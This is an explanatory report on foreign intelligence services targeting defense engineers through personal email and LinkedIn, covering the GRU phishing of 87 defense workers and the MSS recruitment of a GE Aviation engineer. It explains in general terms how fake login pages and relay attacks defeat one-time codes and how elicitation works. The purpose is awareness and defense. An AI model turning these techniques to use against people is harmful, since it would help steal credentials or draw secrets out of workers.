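# State hackers targeting defense engineers through personal email and social media

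## Why spies approach defense workers through private accounts

Foreign intelligence services that want military technology often contact defense workers outside work, through a private Gmail address, a LinkedIn profile or a reply to a job application. A personal account is any email, social media or cloud account that someone holds privately and that the employer neither runs nor monitors. The corporate network is the set of computers, accounts and connections that the employer manages and can monitor. In 2015 and 2016, Russian military hackers targeted the personal accounts of 87 defense workers whom the Associated Press later identified. Chinese, North Korean and Iranian operators have also targeted defense workers through personal accounts.

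Spies approach defense workers through private accounts mostly for practical reasons. Defense ministries and their larger suppliers guard their own systems well, and Lisenbee, a US Air Force officer, argues in *Covert Connections* that the better those defenses get, the more an adversary gains by targeting people instead. Luke McNamara, an analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, similarly says in Help Net Security's *The defense industrial base is a prime target for cyber disruption* that an engineer's own LinkedIn profile is as much a way in as the company firewall. In a passage reproduced in ThreatBeat's *Threats to the Defense Industrial Base*, Google's analysts also list contractors' personal email among the targets they see, and add that such approaches often escape a company's security tools, which cover only the systems the company runs. The pattern extends beyond weapons work.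 *Personal cyberattacks against executives are rising* (Long and Homovich, 2026) dates a surge in digital targeting of company executives to 2024. Google sells security services and sees its own users and clients best, so its observations are good evidence that spies use this route but weaker evidence of how often they do.

### Who holds the secrets

Government staff and serving soldiers know many military secrets, but much of the technical knowledge is at defense contractors, the private companies that develop, make or service military technology for a government. Consultants and retired officers also know some of it.

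People need a security clearance to see classified information. A government grants one after a background investigation, and it allows access up to a certain level. The main US levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. About 5.4 million people were eligible for classified access or a sensitive post as of October 2022, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) reports that about 5 million of them worked for the Defense Department or its contractors. The figure is approximate. GAO checked a sample of the government's clearance statistics for 2024 and found that 63 percent were inaccurate or incomplete.

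The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) decides which US contractors may handle classified material and inspects them afterwards. It oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). Contractors send DCSA a suspicious contact report when they think a foreign service may have approached one of their people. Lisenbee counts more than 26,000 such reports for fiscal 2022, some of them about social media, though many suspicions come to nothing. For 2023, GAO reports only that DCSA judged "thousands" of the incidents it reviewed to be likely foreign attempts to obtain classified information or technology.

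People without a security clearance can also be worth approaching. Mike Burgess, head of the Australian security service ASIO, wrote in the foreword to the Australian Institute of Criminology's *The cost of espionage* (2025) that many countries, some of them friendly, also seek sensitive information that is not classified. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a joint warning about Chinese recruiters. The people it describes as at risk include academics, journalists and think tank staff with only indirect access to government information.

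Engineers' practical knowledge matters as much as documents do. Lisenbee cites research which found that states copying foreign weapons get stuck because they lack the practical knowledge to build them. Two intelligence specialists at the US Air War College told Lisenbee that information five years old can still be highly valuable, which is why retired officers remain targets long after they leave the service. Junior staff are also targets because they know how a system behaves in daily use and who reports to whom.

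### How a stranger finds them

Spies often find defense workers by reading what they have posted online. On one professional networking site, more than 35,000 Australians had profiles indicating access to sensitive and possibly classified information, according to ASIO figures published by the Australian Department of Defence (2025). About 7,000 of them mentioned defense work, and 400 said they worked on AUKUS, the pact under which Australia is to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. ASIO head Mike Burgess said the defense profiles included the specific project, team and critical technologies, according to Cyber Daily.

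People advertise their clearances online because employers pay well for them. "I get that people need to market themselves," Burgess said in remarks carried by SBS News, before calling the habit reckless. Departing US personnel get conflicting advice. Lisenbee notes that military transition offices strongly recommend LinkedIn. But the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's April 2025 notice, *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees*, warns personnel to be careful about posting their clearances at all. Layoffs make this conflict worse. Defense One's *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* (2026) links a year of federal job cuts, which put thousands of government employees and contractors on the job market, to new opportunities for foreign recruiters.

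Spies can get information about defense workers beyond what LinkedIn offers. By GAO's count, two breaches at the US government's personnel office, disclosed in 2015, exposed vetting files on more than 22 million federal employees and contractor staff. According to the Five Eyes agencies, people who answer false job advertisements send in their career histories, and the recruiters rank the résumés by likely access to sensitive information. AI has made the sifting easier. Findings quoted in Security Affairs' *Google* show that Google caught a North Korean group using Google's Gemini model to profile targets and to map technical jobs and salaries at defense and security companies.

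### Stealing a password, planting malware, recruiting a person

The documented cases involve three kinds of approach, and an operation may combine them. The examples below are invented.

Credential phishing uses a false login page to capture a password or a login session. For example, a radar engineer gets an email on a Sunday evening that appears to come from her webmail provider and warns that someone abroad has opened her account. She follows the link and types her password into a page that looks exactly like the real one, without noticing the theft.

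Malware is software that gives an attacker access to a device or takes data from it. For example, an attacker posing as a recruiter for an aerospace company might send a propulsion specialist a job description along with malware disguised as a program for viewing it. If the specialist opens the program on his home laptop, the attacker can then read his files.

Spies can recruit people without hacking. A consultancy offers a retired naval officer $400 for three pages on shipyard capacity, using only public sources. For the fourth assignment, it pays $2,000 and asks what his former colleagues say about delays to the new submarine.

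Intelligence officers call this last technique elicitation, drawing out sensitive information through seemingly ordinary conversation or paid work. It is hard to police because the early steps are usually lawful. Lisenbee points out that in many Western countries a person may write a short paid report for a stranger if it contains nothing secret. By the time the questions turn to sensitive information, the writer has already taken the money.

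Credential phishing and malware usually arrive by spearphishing, a deceptive message written for one person. Russian military hackers who have targeted logistics and technology companies since 2022 typically wrote to a single recipient in that person's language, according to a joint government advisory that the Australian Signals Directorate published. They often wrote from an account they had already hijacked.

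### How a false login page works

In the simplest version, the attacker builds a page that looks like a real service's login screen and sends the target a link to it. The attacker receives whatever the target types. The page then shows an error or redirects the target to the real site, so that it looks as if the target mistyped the password.

Multi-factor authentication was meant to prevent this. An attacker who has only the password cannot get in, because the login also requires something else, commonly a one-time code that arrives by text message or appears in a phone app and expires within a minute or so.

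A relay page gets around the login code by standing between the target and the real service during login. When the target enters a password, the relay immediately submits it to the real site. The site prompts for a code, and the relay shows the same prompt to the target. The target types in the code, and the relay forwards it before it expires. The real site then opens a session by issuing a temporary pass, which lets a user continue without logging in again at every click. The relay receives this pass, so the attacker is logged in and no longer needs the code.

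Security specialists call this a man-in-the-middle attack. The code works as designed, but it shows only that whoever is logging in could get it from the phone, not which page the person typed it into. Security keys and passkeys prevent this because they respond only to the real site's address. The Australian Signals Directorate advisory reports this kind of relaying in some of the Russian campaigns, along with fake login pages that imitated government bodies and Western email providers.

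### What a private mailbox yields

Few people keep classified files in Gmail, and an intruder does not need them to. A typical mailbox holds several other things of use:

- Fragments of work. People send themselves a slide deck to finish at home, or discuss a supplier with a colleague. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners thought the habit common enough to tell organizations to train staff out of using personal accounts for official business. A fragment gains value beside others: the Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Professional networking sites and online job platforms being used to target* (2026) warns that even a small piece of information can be combined with more sensitive reporting.
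- Contacts. The Russian operators in the same advisory searched the accounts they broke into for further people in key positions. Those were mostly company accounts, but a private address book serves as well, and a message from a friend's real address is hard to distrust.
- Travel plans. Airline and hotel confirmations show when an engineer will be abroad, and Burgess has said that foreign services take a particular interest in clearance holders who travel for work.
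- Material for blackmail or recruitment, such as debts, an affair, an illness or a quarrel with a manager. A run of rejected job applications tells a recruiter what to offer.
- Access to other accounts. Most online services send their password resets to an email address, so whoever controls the mailbox can often take over the cloud storage and the LinkedIn profile as well.

How much of this information spies have collected from defense workers is mostly unknown. Outsiders can sometimes tell that a message reached someone and, less often, that the person entered a password. There is usually no public evidence of what an intruder then read or copied.

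### Who is behind an approach

Two intelligence services recur in the cases. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, does much of its hacking through Unit 26165, which security companies track under names such as Fancy Bear, APT28 and Iron Twilight. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, recruits people as well as breaking into computers. The Five Eyes warning of June 2026 concerns the separate intelligence services of China's armed forces, not the MSS.

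Investigators attribute an approach to a state by comparing the attackers' methods, malware and servers with those from earlier incidents, and by considering who would want to target these victims. *Six Signals for Threat Attribution* adds identity artifacts, the traces that operators leave of themselves. No single piece of evidence is enough, because attackers borrow one another's tools and plant false clues. Trend Micro's *Threat Attribution Framework* therefore gives most weight to habits that persist across many campaigns, which are harder to fake than a server address.

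US investigators usually assign a confidence level when they attribute an attack. According to the definitions in the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025), high confidence means that they see no reasonable doubt and no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing but other explanations are possible, and low confidence means that the evidence points to someone but has significant gaps. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* found that only some of governments' public accusations cited evidence and that very few stated how sure the government was.

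A reader can still judge an attribution by its source. The Congressional Research Service ranks a court's finding of guilt highest, followed by a grand jury indictment and then an official statement. Research by security companies ranks below these because the companies usually lack access to intercepted communications and other secret evidence, though they tend to show more of their reasoning. Many of them name only a hacking group and leave it to governments to identify the state behind it. Press reports that rely on unnamed officials rank lower still, and a victim's guess ranks last.

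Recruitment cases rest on different evidence: messages, payments, false identities and sometimes a confession. Defense One reported that when the FBI and the Justice Department seized 13 websites of supposed consulting firms in 2026, they set out their case against Chinese intelligence in a sworn affidavit. An affidavit carries more weight than a press statement but much less than a conviction. Beijing has repeatedly called such accusations "pure fabrication", according to Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026).

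Even a firm attribution establishes only who attempted an intrusion, not whether it succeeded. The Australian Signals Directorate advisory names Unit 26165 without qualification and reports that its operators scouted a maker of railway control equipment, but the issuing agencies could not confirm that the operators gained access.

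## Russian phishing of 87 defense workers, 2015–2016

Between March 2015 and May 2016, the Russian hacking group Fancy Bear sent fake Google security alerts to thousands of people around the world. The Associated Press reported in *Russian Hackers Hunt Hi-Tech Secrets, Exploiting U.S. Weakness* (February 2018) that at least 87 of them worked on military drones, missiles, rockets, stealth fighters, cloud computing or other sensitive technology. The hackers mostly wrote to personal Gmail accounts and occasionally to company ones.

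AP's reporters worked from about 19,000 lines of the hackers' own phishing data, which the US security company SecureWorks had collected. Outsiders rarely see such data from a spy campaign. The data are good evidence of whom the hackers wrote to but much weaker evidence of who fell for the messages, and they contain nothing about what the hackers read afterwards.

### How SecureWorks found the data

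The discovery began on Phishtank, a public website where people report phishing links. According to SecureWorks' *Threat Group-4127 Targets Google Accounts*, the company's researchers found a link there in mid-2015 that led to a copy of Google's login page at a misspelled address containing "accoounts-google". Someone had reported a second link at almost the same time, which used Bitly, a service that shortens web addresses, and led to the same fake page.

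The hackers used Bitly's short links, which hid the misspelled addresses behind them. Bitly also counts the clicks on each link, so the hackers could check which messages had worked. But they forgot to set their Bitly account to private, so SecureWorks' researchers could see that it had produced more than 3,000 short links aimed at more than 1,800 Google accounts.

AP gives a different starting point. In a November 2017 story, which The Christian Science Monitor carried as *Russian hacker groups targeted email accounts around the world*, AP wrote that a SecureWorks researcher reached the Bitly account by working backward from a server tied to one of Fancy Bear's signature pieces of malware. The difference matters for attribution because a malware server connects the account to a particular group, whereas a Phishtank report identifies nobody. The researcher may have used both routes. AP and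 SecureWorks agree that the company then spent months copying the hackers' links.

The long URL behind each of those links contained the target's Gmail address and account name in Base64, a standard way of writing text as letters and digits that any computer can reverse ("ann" becomes "YW5u"). The hackers included the Gmail address so that the false login page would open with it already filled in, as Google's real page often does. Anyone who had the links could decode them to get a list of the targets.

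SecureWorks published its analysis in two parts. The first covers 4,396 links to 1,881 accounts from March to September 2015. The second, *Threat Group 4127 Targets Hillary Clinton Presidential Campaign* (2016), covers 8,909 links to 3,907 accounts from October 2015 to May 2016. The two parts cover about 13,300 links in total, fewer than AP's 19,000 lines, and neither organization explains the difference.

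### Matching addresses to people

Six AP reporters spent eight weeks reducing the 19,000 lines to about 4,700 Gmail addresses and matching roughly half of them to their owners. To check that the data were genuine, they compared the lines with phishing emails that some targets had kept and with similar lists that two other security companies, Trend Micro and ESET, had compiled independently. They also interviewed more than 100 targets across the whole campaign.

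The 87 defense workers were a small part of the phishing campaign, equivalent to less than 2 percent of the targeted addresses, or about 4 percent of those that AP matched to a person. SecureWorks found that most of the accounts in its first batch had some connection to Russia or other former Soviet states. The hackers' most frequent target was a spokesperson for Ukraine's prime minister, whom they tried to phish nine times. Outside the former Soviet states, 64 percent of the targets were government staff, military personnel, government suppliers or aerospace researchers. The rest were mostly writers, journalists and activists whom the Russian government had reason to dislike.

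The true number of defense workers was probably higher than 87, because about half of the addresses were never matched to a name. Engineers at small suppliers are also harder to identify from an email address than politicians.

### One attempt, step by step

James Poss, a retired US Air Force major general, ran a partnership that did drone research for the Federal Aviation Administration. In 2015, as he was about to leave for the Paris Air Show, he received an email that looked like a Google security alert.

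The email to Poss presumably followed the routine that SecureWorks described for the hackers' campaign as a whole. An operator encoded the target's Gmail address and added it to the web address of a fake Google login page. The operator then shortened the resulting link with Bitly and placed it in an email that imitated a warning from Google.

Poss was distracted and clicked the blue prompt, but he did not enter his password. "I clicked on it and instantly knew that I had been had," he told AP. If the link worked like the others, Bitly counted the click and redirected his browser to a fake login page showing his own address above an empty password box.

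With his password, the hackers could have read his mail, perhaps for a long time. SecureWorks researchers judged in *IRON TWILIGHT Supports 'Active Measures'* that the group probably copied mail automatically, given the number of accounts it was attacking. They also warned that the group could keep access to an account by abusing OAuth, which lets people give an app access to their account without sharing their password.

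John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received the same kind of alert on March 19, 2016. According to a federal grand jury's indictment, *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2018), someone followed the email's instructions to change his password through the link, and by about March 21 the hackers had stolen more than 50,000 of his emails.

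Bitly's statistics would show a click for both Poss, who lost nothing, and Podesta, whose entire mailbox was stolen, so they cannot show which clicks led to stolen email.

### The people on the list

The 87 targets were scientists, engineers, managers and others, and most did classified work. Some worked at very large companies, including Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, Boeing, Airbus and General Atomics, and others at small firms. A handful worked for trade groups or for contractors in allied countries, or sat on company boards.

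Fifteen of the 87 workers specialized in drones, the largest group of weapons specialists. The hackers targeted a sensor specialist at General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, a drone that can fly more than 1,000 miles and fire Hellfire missiles. Russia had nothing comparable when AP published its investigation. The hackers also targeted the Gmail account of Michael Buet, an electronics engineer who had worked on long-lasting batteries and high-altitude drones for SunCondor, a small South Carolina company. Buet said its aircraft could fly at 62,000 feet and stay up for five years. The head of SunCondor's parent company admitted to AP that he had not focused on security training.

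Another target was a senior Boeing engineer on the X-37B, a secretive uncrewed US space plane. In May 2015, Russian deputy prime minister Dmitry Rogozin cited an X-37B flight when he warned lawmakers that the United States was pulling ahead in space. Less than two weeks later, the hackers tried to get into the engineer's Gmail account. AP presented the timing as a sign of what Russia wanted. It may be, but the hackers were then producing about 600 phishing links a month, by SecureWorks' count, so some would have been sent close to a relevant speech by chance.

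Several targets worked on cloud computing, which lets people in different places store and share data on the same remote systems. They included a cloud compliance officer at Palantir, a manager of cloud operations at SAP National Security Services and someone at Mellanox Federal Systems, which supplied high-speed storage and networks. All three companies did government work. US intelligence agencies were then moving onto shared cloud systems, starting with a $600 million contract that the CIA gave Amazon in 2013. Someone who runs such a system may know a good deal about the way many agencies store their data, even if they know little about any weapon.

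The hackers were also interested in people with a broad view of the industry. They targeted several members of the Aerospace Industries Association, including its president, Eric Fanning, a former Secretary of the Army. They also targeted Mark Shackelford, a lieutenant general who had served on the board of an aerospace company. *Russian hackers' hit list went way beyond Hillary Clinton*, an earlier AP story published by CBS News, mentions a manager on Lockheed Martin's stealth fighter program.

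SecureWorks also found less obvious targets, including a systems engineer working on a military simulation tool, a security consultant to NATO, and a sales director who sold security products to the US government. The hackers wrote to military spouses in the United States who published articles about military life, perhaps to learn what their husbands and wives were doing.

AP showed the list to Charles Sowell, a former senior adviser in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates US spy agencies. Sowell, who was himself a target, said the people on the list worked on some of the most advanced US technologies.

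### How many people gave up a password

AP's analysis indicated that "as many as 40 percent" of the 87 (about 35 people) clicked on a phishing link. The number who lost any email is probably smaller, because a person who clicked still had to type a password and the hackers then had to use it to get into the account, which multi-factor authentication could have made harder. Poss clicked but did not enter his password. AP does not say how many others did the same.

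A click may not have come from the target, because automatic security scanners and colleagues also open links. SecureWorks wrote only that a click was "likely" to come from a victim.

The click rates also vary a great deal between groups:

| Group | What the figure counts | Share clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Defense workers, March 2015 to May 2016 | 87 people | Up to 40 percent |
| All targets, March to September 2015 | 4,396 links | 59 percent |
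| Clinton campaign email addresses, spring 2016 | 213 links | 9 percent |
| Private Gmail accounts of people in US politics, spring 2016 | 150 links | 27 percent |

The first row counts people and the others count links, so they are hard to compare. If an engineer receives five links and clicks one, the click rate is 100 percent by person but 20 percent by link. The last two rows, which both count links, suggest that people in politics were more likely to click links in their private mail than in their campaign mail, but the groups were small and differed in other ways.

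SecureWorks tried to infer from the hackers' later behavior whether the phishing had worked. Most accounts received several phishing attempts, perhaps because the earlier ones had failed. But among the accounts where someone clicked, 35 percent received no further attempts. SecureWorks thought the hackers might have got into these accounts, though they might also have lost interest or switched to another technique. The company concluded that it could not tell from its data how many accounts the hackers had broken into.

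AP opens by saying that the hackers tricked key contract workers "into exposing their email to theft", which slightly overstates what these numbers show. Its next sentence is more careful and calls what the hackers stole "uncertain". AP describes no case in which they definitely took email from one of the 87 defense workers. They did steal email from others on the wider list, including Colin Powell, the former secretary of state, who told AP that whoever broke into his account "got two years of email".

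The data also cover only one technique, so they leave out anyone whom the group approached only with malware or whose email did not run on Google's systems. An engineer missing from AP's list may therefore still have been a target. SecureWorks made the same point about the 2016 election. Several campaigns did not appear in its data, but some of them did not use Google for email, so the hackers may have tried them another way.

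Even a successful theft might not have helped Russia build anything. AP noted that corruption and international sanctions were holding back the Russian economy. Experts told AP that Russian drones had improved in the years before the investigation, but the phishing data does not connect the improvement to stolen email.

### Almost nobody got a warning

Of the 87 defense workers, 31 agreed to talk to AP. Only one, security consultant Bill Davidson, had heard about the hacking attempt from US officials. "They said we have a Fancy Bear issue we need to talk about," he recalled. An Air Force investigator inspected his computer soon after the attempt in 2015 and found no sign that it had succeeded. Davidson thought he got the visit because he used to work at the Air Force Office of Special Investigations and someone there recognized his name.

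AP had already found the same problem among military and intelligence officials. It identified more than 500 US-based targets in the SecureWorks data, tried to reach more than 190 and interviewed nearly 80 (Satter, Donn and Butler, 2017). Only two had learned of the attempts from the FBI. About a third still worked in government or held security clearances when the hackers wrote to them. Those who heard nothing from the FBI included a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, a former head of Air Force intelligence and a former director of cybersecurity for the Air Force.

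The FBI contacted some victims only after the hackers had published their emails, and did not contact others even then. James Phillips, a retired major, was one of the first people whose emails appeared on DCLeaks, a website the hackers had set up. He found out two months later, when a journalist called him.

The FBI could have warned people earlier. Three people familiar with the matter, including a current and a former government official, told AP that the bureau had known the details of the phishing for more than a year. Its policy also called for notifying targets, according to Daily Excelsior's version of the story, *FBI leaves US targets of Russian hackers in the dark*.

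The FBI declined to answer most of AP's questions, but said it "routinely notifies individuals and organizations of potential threat information". A senior official, speaking anonymously, said the number of attempted hacks had overwhelmed the bureau. He called it an "almost insurmountable problem" and said agents had to prioritize.

Former officials disagreed about whether this was a good excuse. Nicholas Eftimiades, who had worked at the Defense Intelligence Agency and was himself a target, thought it unrealistic to expect the government to contact everyone. Sowell thought the FBI could have done what AP did. He compared the excuse to detectives in a serial killer case complaining that they had received too many tips.

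The volume of hacking only partly explains the FBI's silence. The FBI was dealing with many campaigns at once, while AP's reporters could spend two months on one. But the US targets numbered in the hundreds, and the FBI could have started with the smaller group who held clearances or worked on weapons. Nobody else was clearly responsible for warning them. The Defense Security Service, as DCSA was then called, told AP that it had no oversight of contractors' personal email.

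AP's figure also has limits. It excludes the 56 defense workers who did not give interviews, and their experience may have differed. It counts only warnings from officials, not the automatic ones that email providers send. The Pentagon refused to discuss its response, citing operational security.

### Tracing the hackers to the GRU

In 2016, SecureWorks had moderate confidence that the group behind the phishing operated from Russia and spied for its government. By 2017, the company considered the group "probably" part of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, or sponsored by it, mostly because of the group's choice of targets. Outside the former Soviet countries, 41 percent of the accounts targeted in the 2015 phishing belonged to military personnel or organizations, which fits the GRU's role. SecureWorks acknowledged that it had no direct evidence.

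As further evidence, AP reported that the hackers created more than 95 percent of the links between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Moscow time, Monday to Friday. Faking those hours across thousands of links for more than a year would take discipline, and these hackers had forgotten to make their Bitly account private. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was "not a single piece of evidence" for the accusations.

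Two US indictments in 2018 named alleged members of the group. In July, a grand jury in Washington charged 12 GRU officers over the hacking of the 2016 election. It alleged that one department of Unit 26165, under Major Boris Antonov, specialized in spearphishing and other intrusions against military, political, governmental and private organizations. One of the department's officers, Aleksey Lukashev, allegedly used an account called "john356gh" at a link-shortening service to disguise the link that Podesta received.

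The email to Podesta connects the indictment to SecureWorks' data. In October 2016, almost two years before the charges, SecureWorks' researchers publicly linked the March 19 link to the same Russian hackers (The Washington Times, 2016). AP also found Podesta's address in the data. The list that included the 87 defense workers therefore also included a phishing attempt that a grand jury attributed to a named officer of Unit 26165.

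The other indictment, *United States of America v. Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets* (2018), concerned people much more like the 87. A grand jury in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania charged seven GRU officers over attacks on targets that included Westinghouse, which designs nuclear power plants and supplies fuel for them. Westinghouse had been selling increasing amounts of nuclear fuel to Ukraine. Ivan Yermakov, an officer of Unit 26165 named in both indictments, allegedly began examining the company's networks in November 2014 and researched its employees and their backgrounds in nuclear energy the following month.

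According to the grand jury, Yermakov and others first targeted Westinghouse's corporate network. They registered a web address that spelled the company's name with a "q" instead of a "g" and wrote to at least five employees. When someone entered a password on the fake page, the hackers checked that it worked and then sent the person to the real Westinghouse site so nothing seemed wrong.

The hackers then turned to private email, allegedly using Bitly links on four dates between December 2014 and November 2015 to target the personal accounts of four Westinghouse employees working on advanced reactors. Two employees clicked. The grand jury stated only that this "would have enabled" the theft of their passwords. Although prosecutors could draw on a criminal investigation, the indictment does not allege that the hackers got into either account.

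The Westinghouse employees worked on civilian nuclear power, so their case does not prove who targeted the defense workers, and neither indictment mentions the 87. But the same unit was using the same technique on technical specialists' private accounts, and one of the four dates falls well within the period that AP studied. Together with the Podesta email, this makes a strong case that the GRU also phished the defense workers. No trial has tested that conclusion, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney Brady Announces Charges Against 7 Russian Military Hackers* (2018) includes the usual reminder that an indictment is only an accusation.

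### Later uses of the method

Unit 26165 continued to use false login pages. In their 2025 advisory, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners listed the defense industry among the sectors the unit had targeted in its campaign since 2022. The advisory mostly concerns attacks on organizations, so it is weaker evidence about private accounts than AP's data.

The unit had also become better at hiding. In some campaigns, its links first sent visitors through intermediate sites that checked their location and browser and redirected anyone in the wrong place to a harmless website. A researcher in another country who opened a reported link might have seen nothing suspicious, which would make a discovery like SecureWorks' harder to repeat. Once inside an account, the operators sometimes enrolled it in multi-factor authentication, which made the account look more trustworthy and helped them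 keep their access.

Chinese hackers have used similar methods against aerospace workers. In February 2026, Google's analysts reported that the group APT5 had sent tailored phishing messages to current and former employees of major aerospace and defense contractors, according to a summary by The Hacker News. APT5 has been active since at least 2007. MITRE's *APT5* (2024), an entry in a public catalog of hacking groups, describes it as a China-based group with advanced skills and a particular interest in breaking into networking equipment.

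The Hacker News does not specify which of APT5's messages went to personal addresses. Some very likely did, because people who leave a company normally lose their mailbox there. The passage on contractors' personal email that ThreatBeat reproduced from the same report does not mention APT5. The public summaries do not show how many people responded or what the group obtained.

Russian hackers were still trying to get into private accounts in the summer of 2026, but they no longer always needed a false login page. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Distinct Clusters Target Individuals of Interest to Russia* (2026) covers several Russian operations that abused OAuth or application-specific passwords, which Google issues for apps that cannot handle its normal login. *Fake Conferences, OAuth and WhatsApp* (Paganini, 2026) lists researchers, diplomats and defense staff among the targets. IT Brief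 UK noted that the hackers concentrated on personal accounts rather than corporate ones. These techniques rely on Google's own login features, so a target who looks for a misspelled web address may not find one.

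## The Chinese intelligence officer and the GE Aviation engineer

In early 2017, an engineer at GE Aviation in Ohio got a LinkedIn message inviting him to give a talk at a Chinese university. Xu Yanjun was behind the invitation. He was a career officer in China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) who collected foreign aviation technology. Xu wanted the engineer to bring him GE's files in person, so he did not need to break into the engineer's email the way the Russian hackers tried to with their targets.

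The evidence is also much stronger than in the Russian case. A US jury convicted Xu in November 2021 after seeing messages from his phone, and an appeals court upheld the verdict. He was the first Chinese intelligence officer to be extradited to the United States and tried there.

### An invitation to Nanjing

The engineer, David Zheng, specialized in composite fan blades for jet engines. In the appeals court's opinion, *United States v. Xu*, Judge Davis (2024) wrote that a man named Chen Feng contacted Zheng through LinkedIn in March 2017. Chen invited him to speak at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics (NUAA), one of China's top engineering universities. Zheng testified that the unsolicited invitation flattered him, according to *I know spying when I see it and this is spying*, a trial report by the Cincinnati television station WCPO.

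The two men moved to email. On May 10, Chen asked for a talk on the latest uses of composite materials in aircraft engines, which was GE's specialty. Zheng agreed to the topic on May 15 but warned that "a lot of things can't be shared", according to WCPO's *How the Cincinnati FBI cracked the Chinese spy case at GE Aviation*. That same day, Zheng received an email signed with Chen's name but sent from one of Xu's accounts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018). Zheng did not meet Xu until more than two weeks later.

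GE had strict rules against speaking at foreign universities, and Zheng did not tell his managers about the invitation. His colleagues thought he was going to a family wedding.

On the morning of May 25, Zheng copied five GE training documents onto his personal laptop and left for China. He had no permission to take them, and US law required a license to export them. He testified that he wanted to use them to polish his slides and that he never deliberately shared them.

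Over lunch on June 2, Chen introduced Zheng to Xu, who posed as "Qu Hui", an official of a provincial science and technology association, and gave him a business card in that name. At the lecture that followed, the projector would not work with Zheng's laptop, so Zheng let a student plug a thumb drive into the laptop, which held the five GE documents. Zheng eventually gave the talk, and Chen paid him $3,500 in cash for it and his expenses.

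Zheng then seems to have had second thoughts. He asked the university to delete every copy of his slides, one of which carried the company's logo, and emailed a shorter replacement, according to FBI agent Bradley Hull's *Criminal Complaint* (2018).

It is unclear whether anyone copied the five documents. WCPO could not tell from the court records, and GE called the impact of the trip "minimal". But Xu and his colleagues had copied other visitors' computers in their hotel rooms while the MSS took the visitors to dinner, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. They had the opportunity to copy Zheng's computer too, but there is no public evidence that they did.

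### The lecture as a cover

Much of what Zheng heard about the lecture was true. The university was real, students attended the talk, and Hull has described Chen as a real university official who cooperated with the MSS. Zheng would probably have found nothing wrong with the invitation if he had checked it.

Xu had been using such invitations since at least 2013. According to Davis, Xu and his colleagues invited experts from several foreign aviation companies and generally chose people with connections to China. Before each visit, Chinese aviation specialists met Xu to learn what technology to look for. They met the visitor during the trip, and afterwards judged how valuable the information was and decided what to ask for next. In April 2014, Xu reminded a colleague that an upcoming visitor did not know Xu's real identity, and added, "Do not mention about the materials."

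Academics and engineers often give paid talks, so neither the fee nor detailed technical questions would seem suspicious. Recruiters who pay for consulting reports use a similar pretext. But a lecture also brings the target, often with a laptop, to China, where an MSS officer runs little risk of arrest. By the end of the trip, Zheng had broken GE's rules and accepted money, which probably made it harder for him to report the contact.

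### Why fan blades were worth the effort

The fan at the front of a jet engine draws in air. GE made its fan blades from composites, which are lighter than the metals other companies used, such as titanium, and allow bigger, more fuel-efficient engines. GE first used the technology on a Boeing aircraft in 1995. A GE engineer testified that no other company had managed to duplicate it, according to WCPO's *GE Aviation leaders testify against accused Chinese spy* (2021).

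To build such a fan, a rival would need to know how the blades behave under stress and whether the casing can contain one that breaks off, which it could not learn by looking at a finished fan. GE had learned this through decades of trial and error, and a single engine test cost at least $15 million. GE's test records would let a competitor skip much of that work. The Chinese government wanted its own airliner and advanced engines, and the MSS was helping it catch up.

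Xu was also after military technology. In 2016, he told a colleague that their leaders wanted material on the US F-22 fighter, according to a transcript that Hull read aloud at the trial.

### The FBI takes over

The FBI began investigating Zheng after his trip, and agents searched his home, car and phone on November 1, 2017. GE called him in on the pretext of returning his work laptop, and its security staff questioned him while the FBI secretly watched and listened. Hull said in SpyCast's *Tricked and Extradited* (2026) that FBI agents questioned Zheng for nearly eight hours before he admitted wrongdoing.

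Zheng agreed to help catch Xu, and prosecutors agreed not to charge Zheng. Hull said the deal also barred Zheng from working in aviation again. GE suspended him and then fired him in early 2018. He lost his $130,000 salary, and for months his only income came from delivering food for Uber.

The FBI now controlled what Zheng told Xu. The Justice Department said that agents posed as Zheng, but Hull said on SpyCast that Zheng sent the messages himself, using a long script in English and Mandarin. The script branched according to Xu's replies, so Zheng could answer him at night without an agent present.

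The FBI also obtained a search warrant for Xu's iCloud account, where he had backed up years of iPhone data. It contained a sort of diary and the MSS evaluation form summarizing his career. Agents learned from these files that Xu resented his boss, so they had Zheng complain about a difficult boss too.

The FBI first raised the idea of a second visit by having Zheng offer another lecture during Chinese New Year, when Hull knew the university would be empty. Chen then referred Zheng to Xu. But the indictment's account of this part begins on November 21, with Chen expressing interest in a second visit. The difference matters because the defense later claimed that the FBI had set Xu up.

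### What Xu asked for

On January 8, 2018, Xu wrote that he would ask his research department "what technology is desired". By January 23, he wanted GE's system specifications and design process. When Zheng said that GE's computers might block the email, Xu replied that it might be "inappropriate to send directly from the company".

On February 3, Zheng sent a two-page GE document about the fan casing, with a warning that the information was proprietary. Xu replied with a list of questions about the design of composite blades and casings. Zheng told him that some of the answers were commercial secrets, and Xu suggested discussing them in person.

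On February 5, Xu asked for a list of the files on Zheng's work laptop and explained how to sort and save it. The list would show Xu which files to ask for, though it would contain no designs. GE and the FBI prepared a heavily edited version, and Zheng sent it on February 14.

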